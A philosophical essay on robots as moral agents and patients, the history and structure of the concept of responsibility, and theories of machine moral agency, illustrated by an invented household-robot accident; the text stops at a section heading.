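# Robots as moral agents and moral patients, and who is responsible for what they do

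## What are moral agents and moral patients, and where do robots come in?

Robot ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with robots. People who work in it ask how to build and use such machines, whether a machine could do right or wrong, whether anyone could wrong a machine, and who has to answer when a robot hurts somebody. Much of the field rests on a distinction that is a good deal older than robots. A *moral agent* is a being whose conduct can be morally right or wrong. A *moral patient* is a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly. ("Patient" has its old sense here: the one to whom something happens.)

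Haksar (1998) gives a fuller version in *Moral agents*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Moral agents have duties and are accountable for at least some of what they do, so it makes sense to praise or blame them. Moral patients, whom Haksar calls recipients, have a claim to consideration for their own sakes. A car has no such claim, so somebody who scratches a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour. Philosophers say that a being that counts for its own sake has moral standing.

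Four cases help to keep the two ideas apart: a healthy adult, a newborn, a dog and a river.

The adult is both an agent and a patient. She does wrong if she cheats a friend, and the friend wrongs her by cheating back. The newborn is only a patient. A baby can't judge right from wrong or act on reasons, as the EA Forum (a discussion site about doing good effectively) notes in its entry on moral patienthood. But moral agents still ought to care how the baby fares.

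The dog is more contested. As to agency, most people would say of it what Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, say of a bear that steals food from campers: the animal is conscious and acts with a purpose, but moral requirements don't apply to it, so it deserves no blame. Whether the dog is a patient is an old quarrel. Kantians hold that only persons are ends in themselves, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians give weight to every being that can feel. Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, agrees with Kant that respect for individuals comes before adding up benefits, but extends that respect to every "subject-of-a-life", meaning a being with a mental life of its own whose fate matters to it. Regan drew a deliberately cautious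 line at mentally normal mammals of a year or more, which takes in a grown dog comfortably. (Oddly enough, it leaves out the newborn. But Regan meant the line as a safe minimum and allowed that other beings might qualify.)

The river seems to be neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. Nobody blames it for drowning a village, and on the usual view, people who poison it wrong those who drink from it rather than the river itself. But Janina Loh's overview of the field, *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), lists positions on which all of nature has value in itself, and on those positions the river is a patient too. Which things count as patients depends on what gives a being moral standing, and people who agree about the adult and the baby can disagree completely about that.

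### How the two classes could relate

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out the possible relations between the class of all moral agents, A, and the class of all moral patients, P. The list also opens the paper's 2011 reprint. Logic allows five:

- A and P are identical. Kantians hold this, since they admit only persons to either class.
- A lies wholly inside P. Every agent is a patient, but some patients, such as newborns and dogs, are not agents. Utilitarians hold this, and so does Regan.
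- P lies wholly inside A. Every patient is an agent, and at least one agent is not a patient.
- A and P overlap, and each has members that the other lacks.
- A and P have no members in common.

Floridi and Sanders call complete separation "utterly unrealistic", and any healthy adult is a counterexample, being both an agent and a patient. They are almost as critical of overlap and of P inside A, because both require a *pure agent*, which can act morally but could not, even in principle, be a patient. Their only example is a supernatural being like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but cannot be affected by it, and they don't see what part such a being would play in guiding human conduct. That leaves the two relations in which every agent is also a patient. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likewise reports that all agents are normally understood to be patients too.

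Robots are the reason to take seriously the idea of a pure agent, which can do wrong but can't be wronged. Haksar saw no room for an agent that isn't a patient, except in a weak sense of "agent" that would include robots and corporations. Formosa and colleagues go further by allowing that a future machine might have limited moral agency without consciousness, though they don't think any existing AI system is a genuine agent. They also hold that only conscious beings can be patients, so such a machine would be a pure agent.

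The comparison with Aristotle's God breaks down here. Nothing can touch that God, whereas anyone with a hammer can wreck a robot. What would keep the robot out of P is that it has no experiences, so nothing that happens to it matters to it. It could still lift people out of bed, drive them to work and injure them, which is more than enough of a part in human affairs. And because newborns and dogs would remain patients without being agents, one machine of this kind would be enough to make the classes overlap. (For a Kantian, who admits only persons as patients, P would now lie inside A.)

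Both halves of that argument can be disputed. One can deny that anything without consciousness acts morally, or define the terms more loosely, as Floridi and Sanders do. Their moral agents need no free will, emotions or mental states, so animals and organisations can qualify, and artificial agents can be both moral agents and moral patients. Under that definition, even the dog may be an agent. Much of the disagreement about robots comes from people using "agent" in stronger and weaker senses.

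### What a robot is

Loh extends a definition by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. A robot in the strict sense is an electro-mechanical machine that meets six conditions:

- (a) it has some form of independent body;
- (b) it has at least one processor;
- (c) it has sensors that collect information about the world;
- (d) it has effectors or actuators, parts that turn signals into mechanical processes;
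- (e) its behaviour is autonomous, or at least appears to be;
- (f) it can influence its environment.

Something is a robot if and only if it meets all six conditions. Its shape is irrelevant, and Müller adds that only a tiny share of robots look like humans. Chatbots and ordinary computers are not robots under this definition. In Loh's view, ordinary computers fail (f) and perhaps (a). The DaVinci surgical system does not meet (e) because a surgeon steers its arms, and Loh says drones do not meet (e) either.

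Condition (e), on autonomy, is the weakest. Loh concedes that autonomy, like embodiment and influence, needs more explanation. Here the word has a modest, engineering sense, which Formosa and colleagues illustrate by contrasting a self-driving car, which finds its way without a human at the controls, with a remote-controlled car, which needs constant input. In this sense, a drone that flies a route by itself should count as a robot, and Müller does count autonomous planes. The phrase "appears to be" is a bigger problem, because a machine whose operator is out of sight appears autonomous to everyone in the room. The wording therefore includes some of the remotely steered machines that Loh wants to exclude.

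Products now on sale sit right on this border. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, describes humanoid robots for the home that run on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. By this account the company Figure AI put its Figure 03 into homes for testing in late 2025; it takes commands in ordinary language and learns as it works. Another company, 1X Technologies, sells a robot named NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO reportedly manages 60 to 70 per cent of its work alone. For the rest, a worker in California puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks into the buyer's home through the machine and steers it. (The lawyer gives no source for the percentages.)

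A language model in a browser window is a chatbot, not a robot, but it becomes part of a robot when it is connected to arms and cameras. Loh metaphorically calls the computer the robot's "brain" and counts the whole machine as the robot. This keeps the definition clear but settles little for ethics, where the main interest is in whatever selected the movement. The six conditions also don't help us decide whether one model steering a thousand bodies is one candidate for moral agency or a thousand. NEO raises a different problem, because it clearly meets (e) when it works alone but only appears to meet it when the worker has the headset on, and the family may not notice the change.

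The artist Josef Čapek coined the word "robot" in 1920 from the Czech *robota*, which means work, compulsory service or forced labour. His brother Karel used it in the play *R.U.R. Rossum's Universal Robots* (1921) for humanlike machines that serve people. From the start, the idea of a robot included both an artificial slave and a helper that takes over dull and dangerous work. In the play, the robots refuse to go on serving, turn on their makers and try to take over the world. Loh points out that Karel Čapek also asked what a human being is, what scientists owe the world for the creatures they make, and what it means to grow attached to a being of another kind. The play ends with two robots beginning to fall in love. If that love is real, the robots are very likely moral patients, and forcing them to work wronged them.

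### Three fields of research

Loh divides robot ethics into three fields, and two of them follow the distinction between agents and patients.

Researchers who study robots as possible *agents* ask whether a robot could act morally and what abilities it would need. Proposed abilities include freedom, judgement and consciousness, and some would add empathy and emotion. Loh thought in 2019 that no existing robot was a candidate for moral agency, though robots were candidates for being moral patients.

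Researchers who study robots as possible *moral patients* ask how people should treat them and what value robots have, even if they can't act morally. Loh includes here company codes of ethics, robots in therapy, love affairs with robots, their "enslavement" and their rights. Humans remain responsible in all these cases. Owners shape a robot's behaviour by personalising it, within limits set by manufacturers or the law. Loh's topics seem to raise two different questions. One is how to use robots well, as when a hospital considers giving its patients a robotic companion. The other is whether robots have moral standing, as when someone asks whether switching the companion off would harm it. Only the second question concerns robots as possible moral patients in the sense defined above.

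The remaining field, *inclusive approaches*, is younger. Loh's earlier German survey, *Roboterethik*, mentioned only agents and patients; the 2019 paper adds inclusive approaches. Their supporters object that the other research treats the human being as the normal case and measures everything else against it. They prefer to understand abilities such as agency as arising from interactions between beings, so they study what happens between a person and a robot rather than the robot's internal properties.

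The paper *Patiency is not a virtue* argues that we can't discover whether robots should have moral agency or patiency, because societies keep changing both their machines and their ethical systems. Societies would instead have to decide what place robots have. That seems right about what to build, but it is less convincing about a robot that already exists, because if the robot can suffer, deciding otherwise doesn't change that.

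### Does the subject exist?

Critics have brought two charges against robot ethics, and Loh answers both.

One objection to robot ethics is that it has no proper subject matter, because ethics does not deal with sticks and stones. Loh replies that robots can have a place in ethics without being moral agents. People see value in landscapes, ecosystems, houses, cars and smartphones, and ethics is the discipline in which to discuss what kind of value a machine might have. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that robots are moral patients in the strict sense. A smartphone's value to its owner doesn't make it a patient in that sense, and Loh uses "patient" loosely enough to cover things whose value is purely instrumental. A simpler reply would be that people make robots, sell them and get hurt by them, and ethics could examine all of that even if robots had no more moral status than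 stones.

The other objection is that robot ethics raises no new questions. Loh largely agrees that the questions are traditional ones (what agency requires, which values to build into a machine, where to keep relying on human expertise), but points out that the same objection would count against animal ethics, climate ethics and the ethics of health care. That is fair, though it may concede too much. Thinking about dogs, newborns and rivers never required anyone to consider an agent that is not a patient. Thinking about corporations perhaps did, as Haksar's remark suggests, but a corporation, unlike a robot, is made up of people.

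### The household robot

An invented case will help test the arguments. A couple buys a humanoid robot for their house. A language model turns their requests into movements, and the control software adjusts with use. Over several months the robot has adapted to the couple's liking for things done quickly, and it now takes the hallway corner at speed because there is hardly ever anyone on the other side. When it gets stuck, a worker at the manufacturer's office steers it remotely. One evening a visiting friend steps out into the hallway, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her wrist.

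If the worker was steering and had looked away, the worker did wrong, and the robot was no more an agent than a remote-controlled car. If nobody was steering, there are still the couple, who encouraged haste without thinking of guests, and the engineers, who built a machine that learns such habits, though none of them chose this speed at this corner. Anyone who claims that the robot itself did wrong has to show that it is a moral agent.

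Who is responsible for the broken wrist is a separate question. If the couple's dog had knocked the visitor over, the dog would have done nothing wrong, but the couple would still bear some responsibility. With the robot, there are more people to consider. The lawyer on Mondaq names the hardware maker, the model developer, the company that put the parts together, and the owner who gave an unclear command. This case also involves the remote worker and the worker's employer. Each of them may have known or controlled too little to be responsible for what happened.

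Suppose the visitor's brother loses his temper and kicks the robot down the stairs. He wrongs the couple, who paid for it. If he kicked the dog, he would also wrong the dog, at least for anyone who accepts that dogs are moral patients. Whether he wrongs the robot depends on whether it has moral standing, which is a separate question from whether it was to blame for the accident. The robot might be to blame and have no standing, or it might be as blameless as the dog and still have a claim not to be kicked.

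## Where does the idea of responsibility come from, and what does it require?

Someone who asks who is responsible for the visitor's broken wrist may want to know what caused the fall, whose job it was to prevent it, who should pay, or who deserves the blame. English uses "responsible" for all of these, and the word's history explains some of the confusion. Loh also bases a definition of responsibility on that history, and anyone who accepts the definition has already largely ruled out today's robots as responsible agents.

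### From Latin to English

The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin verb *respondere*, to answer. The Keywords Project's *Responsibility*, an entry in an online guide to contested English words, defines the verb as replying in a formal or official capacity. It combines *re-*, "back", with *spondere*, "to pledge", so its oldest sense was probably closer to returning a promise than to replying in conversation.

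The adjective for "responsible" came into use in medieval French. Franzini Tibaldeo (2024), in *The wisdom of language*, cites *responsavle* from 1284, a feudal term for someone who had to pay a lord the annuity on a church estate for life, and *responsable* from 1309. German speakers built their own noun, *Verantwortung*, around *Antwort* ("answer"). Loh dates the German adjective to the seventeenth century, but Franzini Tibaldeo has examples of the noun from around 1500.

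The English noun *responsibility* dates from at least 1642, though philosophers often date it to 1787, the year the first *Federalist Papers* came out. In the Oxford English Dictionary's first quotation, from 1642, a group of vintners had reason to confide in the "judgement and responsibility" of the King's counsel, and the word means trustworthiness. The dictionary's first example of the word meaning accountability dates from 1737 and again seems to involve money. In it, a man's conscience won't acquit him of a "Deficiency" until he has made it up or atoned for it.

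In *Federalist* No. 63, which the dictionary dates to 1788, the author (probably James Madison) argued for a Senate and wrote that responsibility "must be limited to objects within the power of the responsible party". He added that voters must be able to judge how their representatives used that power, which is hard if the representatives leave office before a slow policy has had its effects.

Writers of the period very often used the noun "responsibility" when writing about government. An English pamphlet of 1765 complained of an "adviser without office or responsibility", and Edmund Burke wrote in 1797 of a responsibility that lay on ministers "entire and undivided". French readers picked up the noun in the 1780s, partly from newspaper reports of debates in London. Jacques Necker, who had run the royal finances, used it in a book of 1784 that reportedly sold 80,000 copies. John Stuart Mill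 wrote about responsibility in the mid-nineteenth century in discussing representative government. Max Weber's "ethics of responsibility" was an ethics for politicians, who in his view had to reckon with the consequences of their actions and couldn't use the purity of their principles as an excuse.

In the twentieth century, philosophers used the word "responsibility" mainly in debates about free will. They asked whether anybody could be responsible for anything if every choice had causes that reached back before the chooser's birth. The worry is far older than the word: Aristotle had examined when force and ignorance excuse people, and Kant wrote of *Zurechnung*, or imputation, which means charging an act to a person as its author. Richard McKeon pointed out this history in a 1957 essay, and Paul Ricoeur later drew on it. In *Justice and Fundamental Anthropology*, a review of Ricoeur's book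 *The Just*, MacCammon writes that Ricoeur saw imputation as the ancestor and founding concept of responsibility, and thought modern law was losing touch with it because French courts had begun to make people compensate for damage even when they were not at fault.

### Did factories make the concept necessary?

Loh theorizes that people needed the concept of responsibility because the older concepts of duty and guilt were not enough. Those concepts work well enough when one person does something to another, but fall short when many people contribute to an action within an opaque hierarchy. Loh gives the industrial revolution as an example. In this theory, responsibility is a tool for bringing order to such situations.

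People were using the noun "responsibility" to mean accountability in 1737, before the industrial revolution had got going, which is awkward for Loh's account. The examples from the 1760s concern ministers and advisers. But decisions in a royal government already passed through many hands. The law held that the king could do no wrong, ministers advised him, and officials carried out the orders. So Loh may be right about the kind of situation that produced the idea, but wrong about where that situation first arose.

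Industry did matter later. Loh dates the systematic use of the term to the early nineteenth century, which fits factories better. Accidents at work and on the railways caused injuries for which no single person was obviously at fault, and insurers and states began to spread the cost and put more effort into prevention. This development gives Loh some support, and it is also the one that worried Ricoeur.

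### Stairs, slaves and pigs

Courts dealt with harm done by things, animals and slaves long before the word "responsibility" existed. In England, an inquest jury could find that an animal or object had caused a death. It then became a *deodand*, a gift to God, and the Crown could claim it or its value. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* retells the case of William Bonefaunt, who fell from the top of a London stair while drunk and died in the thirteenth century. The jury valued the stair at sixpence and recorded that a person, one of the sheriffs, "will answer" for it.

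In 1845, Lord Campbell asked the House of Lords to abolish the rules of deodand, under which a thing that caused a person's death was forfeit. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he explained that if a man took Campbell's sword without permission and killed somebody with it, Campbell lost the sword. If a man fell to his death from a moving waggon, the waggon, the horses and the load were all forfeit, but if he fell while climbing a stationary one, only the wheel under him was. A ship was forfeit if a man fell from it to his death in fresh water, but not in salt water. Campbell insisted that none of this punished the owner, and that the law didn't apply where malice or culpable negligence had made the death a crime. The 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica article *Deodand* likewise limits the practice to deaths "without the fault of any reasonable creature".

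Juries took a freer view. In 1272, William le Cupere used a ladder to climb a church in pursuit of two pigeons and died when he fell through an opening in the belfry. The jury forfeited the ladder, although he had not fallen from it. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jurors were targeting the local prior, who had to pay a fine over the same ladder. After nine people died in a railway crash at Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, the jury set a deodand of £1,000 and attached "great blame" to the company for putting the third-class coaches close to the engine, where the heavy goods behind could crush them. Sometimes the proceeds went to the bereaved. When the stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 because his parachute failed to open, the Treasury received the parachute and gave it to a fund for his widow.

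So juries were using a rule about things to hold people responsible and to help victims, but it did neither well. In the Commons debate of 1846, also recorded in Hansard, one member defended deodands as the only cheap and ready compensation that the poor ever got. The Attorney General objected that the payment depended on the value of the instrument rather than the extent of the injury. Parliament abolished deodands from 1 September 1846, in an Act reproduced in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, and in the same year gave relatives a right to claim damages for a death.

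*The Slave as Man* (2010), a chapter on Roman slavery, describes how someone wronged by a slave could bring a *noxal action* under Roman law against the master, who had to pay the damages or hand over the slave. The practice grew out of private vengeance, and the payment was at first an agreed price for giving up revenge. Owners of four-footed animals had the same choice. If the animal changed owners, the claim was then against the new owner, and it lapsed if the animal died before the case was properly under way. The jurist Ulpian held that an animal can't commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason, so the owner's liability didn't imply that the animal was guilty.

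But the slave could reason. He could understand what he had done, explain it and be sorry for it, and the law still gave his master the same choice as the owner of an ox. We therefore can't infer what a being is able to do from the legal procedure applied to it.

The animal trials are harder to interpret. In 1386 the authorities of Falaise in France convicted a pig of killing an infant. According to *Medieval Animal Trials* (2013), they dressed the sow in a waistcoat, gloves, drawers and a human mask, then hanged her, at a cost of ten sous and ten deniers. The London Review of Books' *Animal Trials*, following the historian E. P. Evans, notes that courts generally did not hold the owners responsible and sometimes compensated them for the loss of the animal, so the trials were not a way of collecting money from anyone.

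*Medieval Animal Trials* interprets such cases as evidence that people had come to see animals as almost human, with similar reason and morality, and so as deserving punishment. That may be right, but the costume is weak evidence for it. If the townspeople thought a sow could answer for herself as she was, it is hard to see why they put a mask on her. They may have acted for their own sake instead, to show that they would not ignore a child's death. A court in ancient Athens dealt with unidentified killers and also with animals and objects that had caused a death. In all these cases, someone had been killed and there was no known person to charge.

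On balance, deodands and noxal surrender settled who lost what, and only the animal trials even looked like treating the culprit as answerable. (Lawyers who now propose to treat robots like animals borrow the liability and leave out the gallows.)

### The five places

Loh draws three points from the history of the word "responsibility" and calls them a minimal definition. First, to be responsible is to be answerable, or able to give an account of what one has done. Second, responsibility is normative. The sun is responsible for melting candle wax only metaphorically, because it can't explain itself. But when people call someone responsible for a killing, they usually expect her to explain herself and accept her guilt. Third, a responsible person has the psychological capacities for autonomy, judgement and reflection.

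If responsibility is a matter of answering, then somebody answers for something, to someone, on account of someone affected, and by some standard. Loh calls these the five places of responsibility. Alfred Schütz, who Loh says was the first to treat responsibility explicitly as a relation, counted two, and later writers have counted as many as seven. Loh's example is a stolen book. The last column of the table below adds a variant in which the owner is a friend of the thief and never goes to the police.

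| Place | Question | In court | Between friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who must answer? | The thief | The thief |
| Object | For what? | The theft | The theft |
| Authority | To whom? | The judge | The thief's conscience |
| Addressee | On whose account? | The owner | The friend |
| Normative criteria | By what standard? | The criminal code | The moral rule against stealing |

One act can therefore create two responsibilities, and settling one does not settle the other. A thief who stole from a friend may still owe him an apology after serving his sentence.

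Loh holds that people are responsible only for actions and their consequences, so the object is strictly the theft, not the book. Similarly, parents are responsible for their children in that they must do what the children's well-being requires. The object can lie in the past or in the future. The thief has *backward-looking* responsibility for what he did, and a librarian has *forward-looking* responsibility for keeping the books safe. (Loh's paper reverses the labels "ex ante" and "ex post" for these.) It is sometimes unclear from the wording which kind is meant. "Humans are responsible for climate change" may mean that they caused it or that they have to do something about it, and one can accept either claim without the other.

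Authority and addressee are the two places people most easily confuse. The judge is the authority who hears the case, and the owner is the addressee, the reason there is a case. Loh quotes Birgit Albs's remark, "no plaintiff, no judge". The distinction matters because, in Loh's view, an authority must be able to demand and weigh an answer, whereas an addressee needs no abilities at all. A newborn can't demand an answer from anyone, but is still the addressee when a nurse has to answer for neglecting it. Loh also allows the violated norm itself to be an addressee, which seems to stretch the idea too far, since nothing happens to a law when somebody breaks it. A machine that could never be the subject of responsibility might still fill one of the other places.

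The criteria determine whether the responsibility is moral, legal, political or economic. They come from outside the concept of responsibility, and Loh admits that they need to be justified by further norms, and so on without end. Two people can agree about who did what to whom and still disagree about responsibility because they apply different criteria.

### One shipwreck, several responsibilities

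We can apply the five places to a claim once we know what sort of claim it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two everyday uses of "responsible" and "responsibility" that differ from the moral sense that concerns philosophers. We can say that heavy spring rain is responsible for the lush vegetation, or that it is a judge's responsibility to instruct the jury.

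The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a sea captain who drank every night of his last voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of those on board because that was his job (*role responsibility*). He claimed that the storms were responsible for the loss (*causal responsibility*). Some people thought he must be mad, but doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control what he did (*capacity responsibility*). The courts held him responsible, so he had to face punishment and pay damages (*liability responsibility*).

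Someone or something can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others, both in ordinary life and in the hallway case. The robot caused the visitor's fall, so it has causal responsibility, as a loose stair carpet might have had. If the remote worker's job was to watch the corridor, she had role responsibility even on evenings when nothing happened. The manufacturer may be liable for the medical bills even if no one there did anything wrong. Speakers often switch between these meanings. After the British interest-rate scandal of 2012, the Chancellor of the Exchequer announced that "those responsible should be held responsible", and the Keywords Project points out that he could have meant the traders, their chief executives or both.

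Moral philosophers have since distinguished kinds of moral responsibility. In a 1996 essay, Gary Watson separated *attributability* from *accountability*, and David Shoemaker later added *answerability*. In the case of the book thief, the theft is attributable to him if it expresses something about him, such as greed or contempt for his friend. He is answerable for it if it makes sense to ask him why he did it and to assess his reasons. He is accountable for it if others may make demands on him, resent him or penalise him. Shoemaker thinks a person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. For example, a psychopath's cruelty may be attributable to him, although he can't grasp other people's claims on him well enough to be fully accountable. Angela Smith has replied that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. The dispute matters for robots because, if Shoemaker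 is right, a robot might be responsible in one way but not another, and "the robot is not responsible" would then be too imprecise.

### What the subject needs

Loh's list of capacities falls into three groups:

- the ability to *communicate*;
- *autonomy*, which includes knowing the consequences of what one does, being aware of the context and its history, being a person, and having some scope of influence;
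- *judgement*, which includes reflection and rationality, and also what Loh calls interpersonal institutions, such as promising, trust and reliability.

Some of these are odd to describe as capacities of a single being. One person can have the ability to take part in the institution of promising, but she can't have the institution on her own, any more than she can have a currency on her own.

Loh argues that all three groups of abilities come in degrees and that people need years to acquire them. A four-year-old who pockets a book from a shop has some idea that the shopkeeper won't like it. At twelve, the same child can explain why stealing is wrong, and an adult can also foresee what the loss means to a shop that barely breaks even. Since people can be more or less articulate, autonomous and reasonable, Loh concludes that responsibility is a matter of degree.

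Responsibility plausibly comes in degrees, but this doesn't follow just because the capacities it requires do. Height comes in degrees too, and a fairground ride may still have a sharp minimum. Legal systems use both thresholds and degrees. They set ages below which a child can't commit a crime, and English law recognises diminished responsibility, a defence for killers with impaired mental control. Similarly, there could be a threshold below which a being can't be responsible at all, with degrees above it. Anyone who wants to credit a machine with a small amount of responsibility has to show that it is over the threshold, not just that it has the capacities to a small degree.

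Even a capable adult is not to blame for everything she does. Two further conditions concern the particular occasion, and both go back to Aristotle's discussion of force and ignorance. The *control condition* requires that the act or omission was, in the relevant sense, up to her. If the worker's headset freezes for two seconds just as the visitor steps out, she can't be to blame for those two seconds. Madison's line about objects within the power of the responsible party is a political version of this condition. The *knowledge condition* requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might come of it. If nobody told her that the couple had guests, she has an excuse, unless a glance at the camera would have shown her a third coat in the hall.

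Philosophers disagree about what control involves. On a traditional view, people have control only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with cases like this one. A man decides to steal a book. Unknown to him, somebody has put a device in his brain that would have forced the decision if he had wavered, but he never wavers and the device does nothing. He couldn't have avoided stealing, yet he seems as guilty as any other thief. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that people have enough control to be responsible if they act from their own way of deciding and it responds to reasons. This view is more interesting for machines, because responding to reasons sounds like something engineers could at least try to build.

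A person can also meet both conditions before the harm occurs. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship sank, but he was still responsible because he had control when he started drinking and knew how alcohol affects a navigator. Aristotle approved of laws that doubled the penalty for offenders who were drunk.

Loh treats knowledge and scope of influence as part of autonomy, and so as capacities. This blurs a useful distinction between a person's general abilities and the knowledge and control they have in a particular case. Someone may be able to foresee consequences in general but have no means of foreseeing a specific consequence. The distinction matters for machines that learn, where competent people may have lacked the knowledge or control that the case required.

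### Can a word's origin show who is responsible?

Loh bases a claim about who can be responsible on the meaning of the word. "Responsible" means answerable, and answering requires communication, autonomy and judgement, so only a being with those capacities can be a subject of responsibility.

Inferring the nature of responsibility from *respondere* is a weak argument if it rests only on the word's origin. "Malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", but mosquitoes spread the disease. *The two senses of etymology* distinguishes the modern, scientific study of word origins from an older, "truth-seeking" kind that was common from antiquity to the eighteenth century. The inference from *respondere* looks uncomfortably like the older kind.

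Scholars disagree about what the history of the word shows. *From 'Respondere' to 'Responsibility'* (2022), a chapter on the law between states, concludes that the legal term conveys only that someone may have to answer for what they did or failed to do. The term itself doesn't specify the preconditions of liability or the source of the duty. Franzini Tibaldeo draws more from the word, finding an original meaning that concerns relations between people and the future. According to MacCammon, Ricoeur went back to imputation and found a link between persons and their own past acts. Turkish *sorum* comes from a verb for being asked, which fits Loh's account. The Greek word has a different root and also means blame, burden or charge, though Greeks presumably blame wrongdoers much as Germans do.

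"Answer" is also ambiguous. The feudal tenant of 1284 answered by paying, and a dead man's estate answers by settling his debts, though it has no judgement and can't give reasons. If answering means meeting an obligation, almost anything with assets can do it. Loh means answering with reasons, which requires a mind of some kind, or something that functions as one. But the history of the word doesn't show that this is its true meaning. The Latin doesn't include autonomy or reflection, which make up the psychological part of Loh's definition.

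There is a better argument for much the same conclusion. When the owner of the book blames the thief, she judges his conduct to be bad, but she also wants him to see what he did to her, admit it and make it good. P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) put reactions such as resentment and gratitude at the centre of responsibility, and later philosophers, including Watson, described blame as a demand addressed to someone. Such a demand is pointless when addressed to something that can't understand it, such as the stair.

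This argument covers less ground than Loh's, because it applies only to accountability and not to who should pay or whose job it was to keep watch. It also needs a correction about time, since the thief only has to be able to understand such a demand when he takes the book. If he has a stroke the next day and never understands speech again, he can no longer answer anybody, but he still did wrong, and his friend may reasonably go on thinking so. Being able to communicate afterwards matters for a trial or an apology, so Loh's first group of capacities seems to belong with calling people to account.

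The remaining requirement is that the subject could, at the time, recognise other people's claims and act on them. A newborn or a stair can't do this, and a sow very probably can't, but the Roman slave could, even if his master's lawyers said otherwise. For a robot, it is unclear whether recognising a claim requires a conscious mind or only reliably adjusting its behaviour when someone has a claim on it.

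## Can a robot count as a moral agent without a human mind?

Some philosophers think a machine could be a moral agent without consciousness or anything else much like a human mind, but they disagree about what it would need instead. Some require only that its behaviour changes in certain ways. Others require behaviour that looks deliberate, or the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation and act on it. The household robot easily meets the weakest of these conditions, but it is doubtful whether it meets the strongest.

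### Agency seen from outside

Floridi and Sanders define an agent by three abilities that an observer can check from the outside. An agent is *interactive* if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, *autonomous* if it can also change its state without one, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The household robot seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It stops when somebody calls its name, and at night it goes to its charger without a command. After months with an impatient couple, it takes the hallway corner faster than when it was new. A thermostat with a timer is interactive and perhaps autonomous, but it isn't adaptable because it never changes the temperature at which it turns on the heating.

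What an observer finds depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features she has chosen to look at. In one of the pair's examples, three people discuss the same object. A collector says it has had a single owner, a hobby mechanic says the engine isn't the original, and an economist says spare parts are expensive. All three are describing one vehicle, probably a car, at different levels of abstraction.

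The couple look at what they ask for and how the robot moves, and at that level the robot changes its own rules. An engineer who reads the code may see a learning procedure that never changes. It still works out a speed from the record of past trips, just as it did on the day the couple unpacked the robot. At the engineer's level the robot isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this because they think a thing can be an agent only at some level. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, notes that people aren't agents either at a level so low that an observer sees only the mechanical workings of their bodies.

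Floridi and Sanders move from agents to moral agents by treating morality as a threshold on observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose the threshold is that the robot must never exceed walking pace within a metre of a person. If the robot does so once, it is evil, even if it has made ten thousand deliveries without an accident. Very few people would count as good by that standard. One could allow for rare lapses, but somebody would then have to decide how many injuries a good robot may cause, and the definition of an agent provides no basis for choosing that number.

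A more basic difficulty is that crossing a threshold need not be a moral failing. Water that contains more lead than a water company's limit is bad water, but it hasn't done anything wrong. The three abilities do distinguish the robot from the water, but it is still unclear why a thing that responds, starts by itself and adapts should be subject to moral rules rather than just safety limits. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on the pair's work, criticises the three criteria and the use of thresholds to describe systems as moral agents. The definition is still useful for the narrower purpose of identifying harms that came from a machine's own operation rather than from anybody's command.

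### Looking deliberate

Sullins builds on this view but requires more. He considers a robot a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

Sullins uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense and excludes any robot that is even "temporarily behaving" as a remote-controlled one. This rules out the household robot whenever the worker is steering it. Autonomy alone isn't enough for moral agency, since bacteria and computer viruses have it too.

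Behaviour is intentional, for this purpose, if it is so complex that people have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Nobody has to prove that the intention is real. People would naturally say that the robot wanted to get the tray to the living room. But they don't need to say that it meant to hurt the visitor, because "it didn't expect anyone there" is enough to explain the collision. If the robot did wrong, the wrong looks more like carelessness than malice. Sullins discusses an essay by Daniel Dennett on the murderous computer HAL. Dennett counted negligence among the guilty states that a machine might one day be in.

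Carelessness is wrong only in someone who ought to take care, so we need to ask whether the robot has a responsibility to do so. Sullins imagines a robot nurse whose behaviour makes sense only if we credit it with the "belief" that it has a duty to its patients. This belief, too, may be only apparent, as long as it guides the machine when it meets a moral problem. If the household robot slowed down at the corner whenever there was an unfamiliar coat in the hall, we might say that it was looking out for guests. It doesn't do anything like that, so it probably fails this test.

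Sullins said in 2006 that a robot nurse like this was not yet available. He also wrote that even the modest robots of the time were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. Both claims can be true, but only because whether a robot counts as a moral agent depends so heavily on the level of abstraction.

Sullins supports his view with the example of guide dogs. On the usual model, we blame the user of a tool, not the tool. People have bred and trained dogs for their own ends for thousands of years, so a guide dog is in a sense a technology, yet we praise the dog as well as its trainer. Sullins thought some robots already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer, though none had anything like a dog's mind. Balogh (2019) challenges the analogy in *Probing Networked Agency*. One reason for caution is that praising a dog is also a way of training it, so the praise doesn't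 show that anyone thinks the dog has met a moral demand.

### If a company can be an agent

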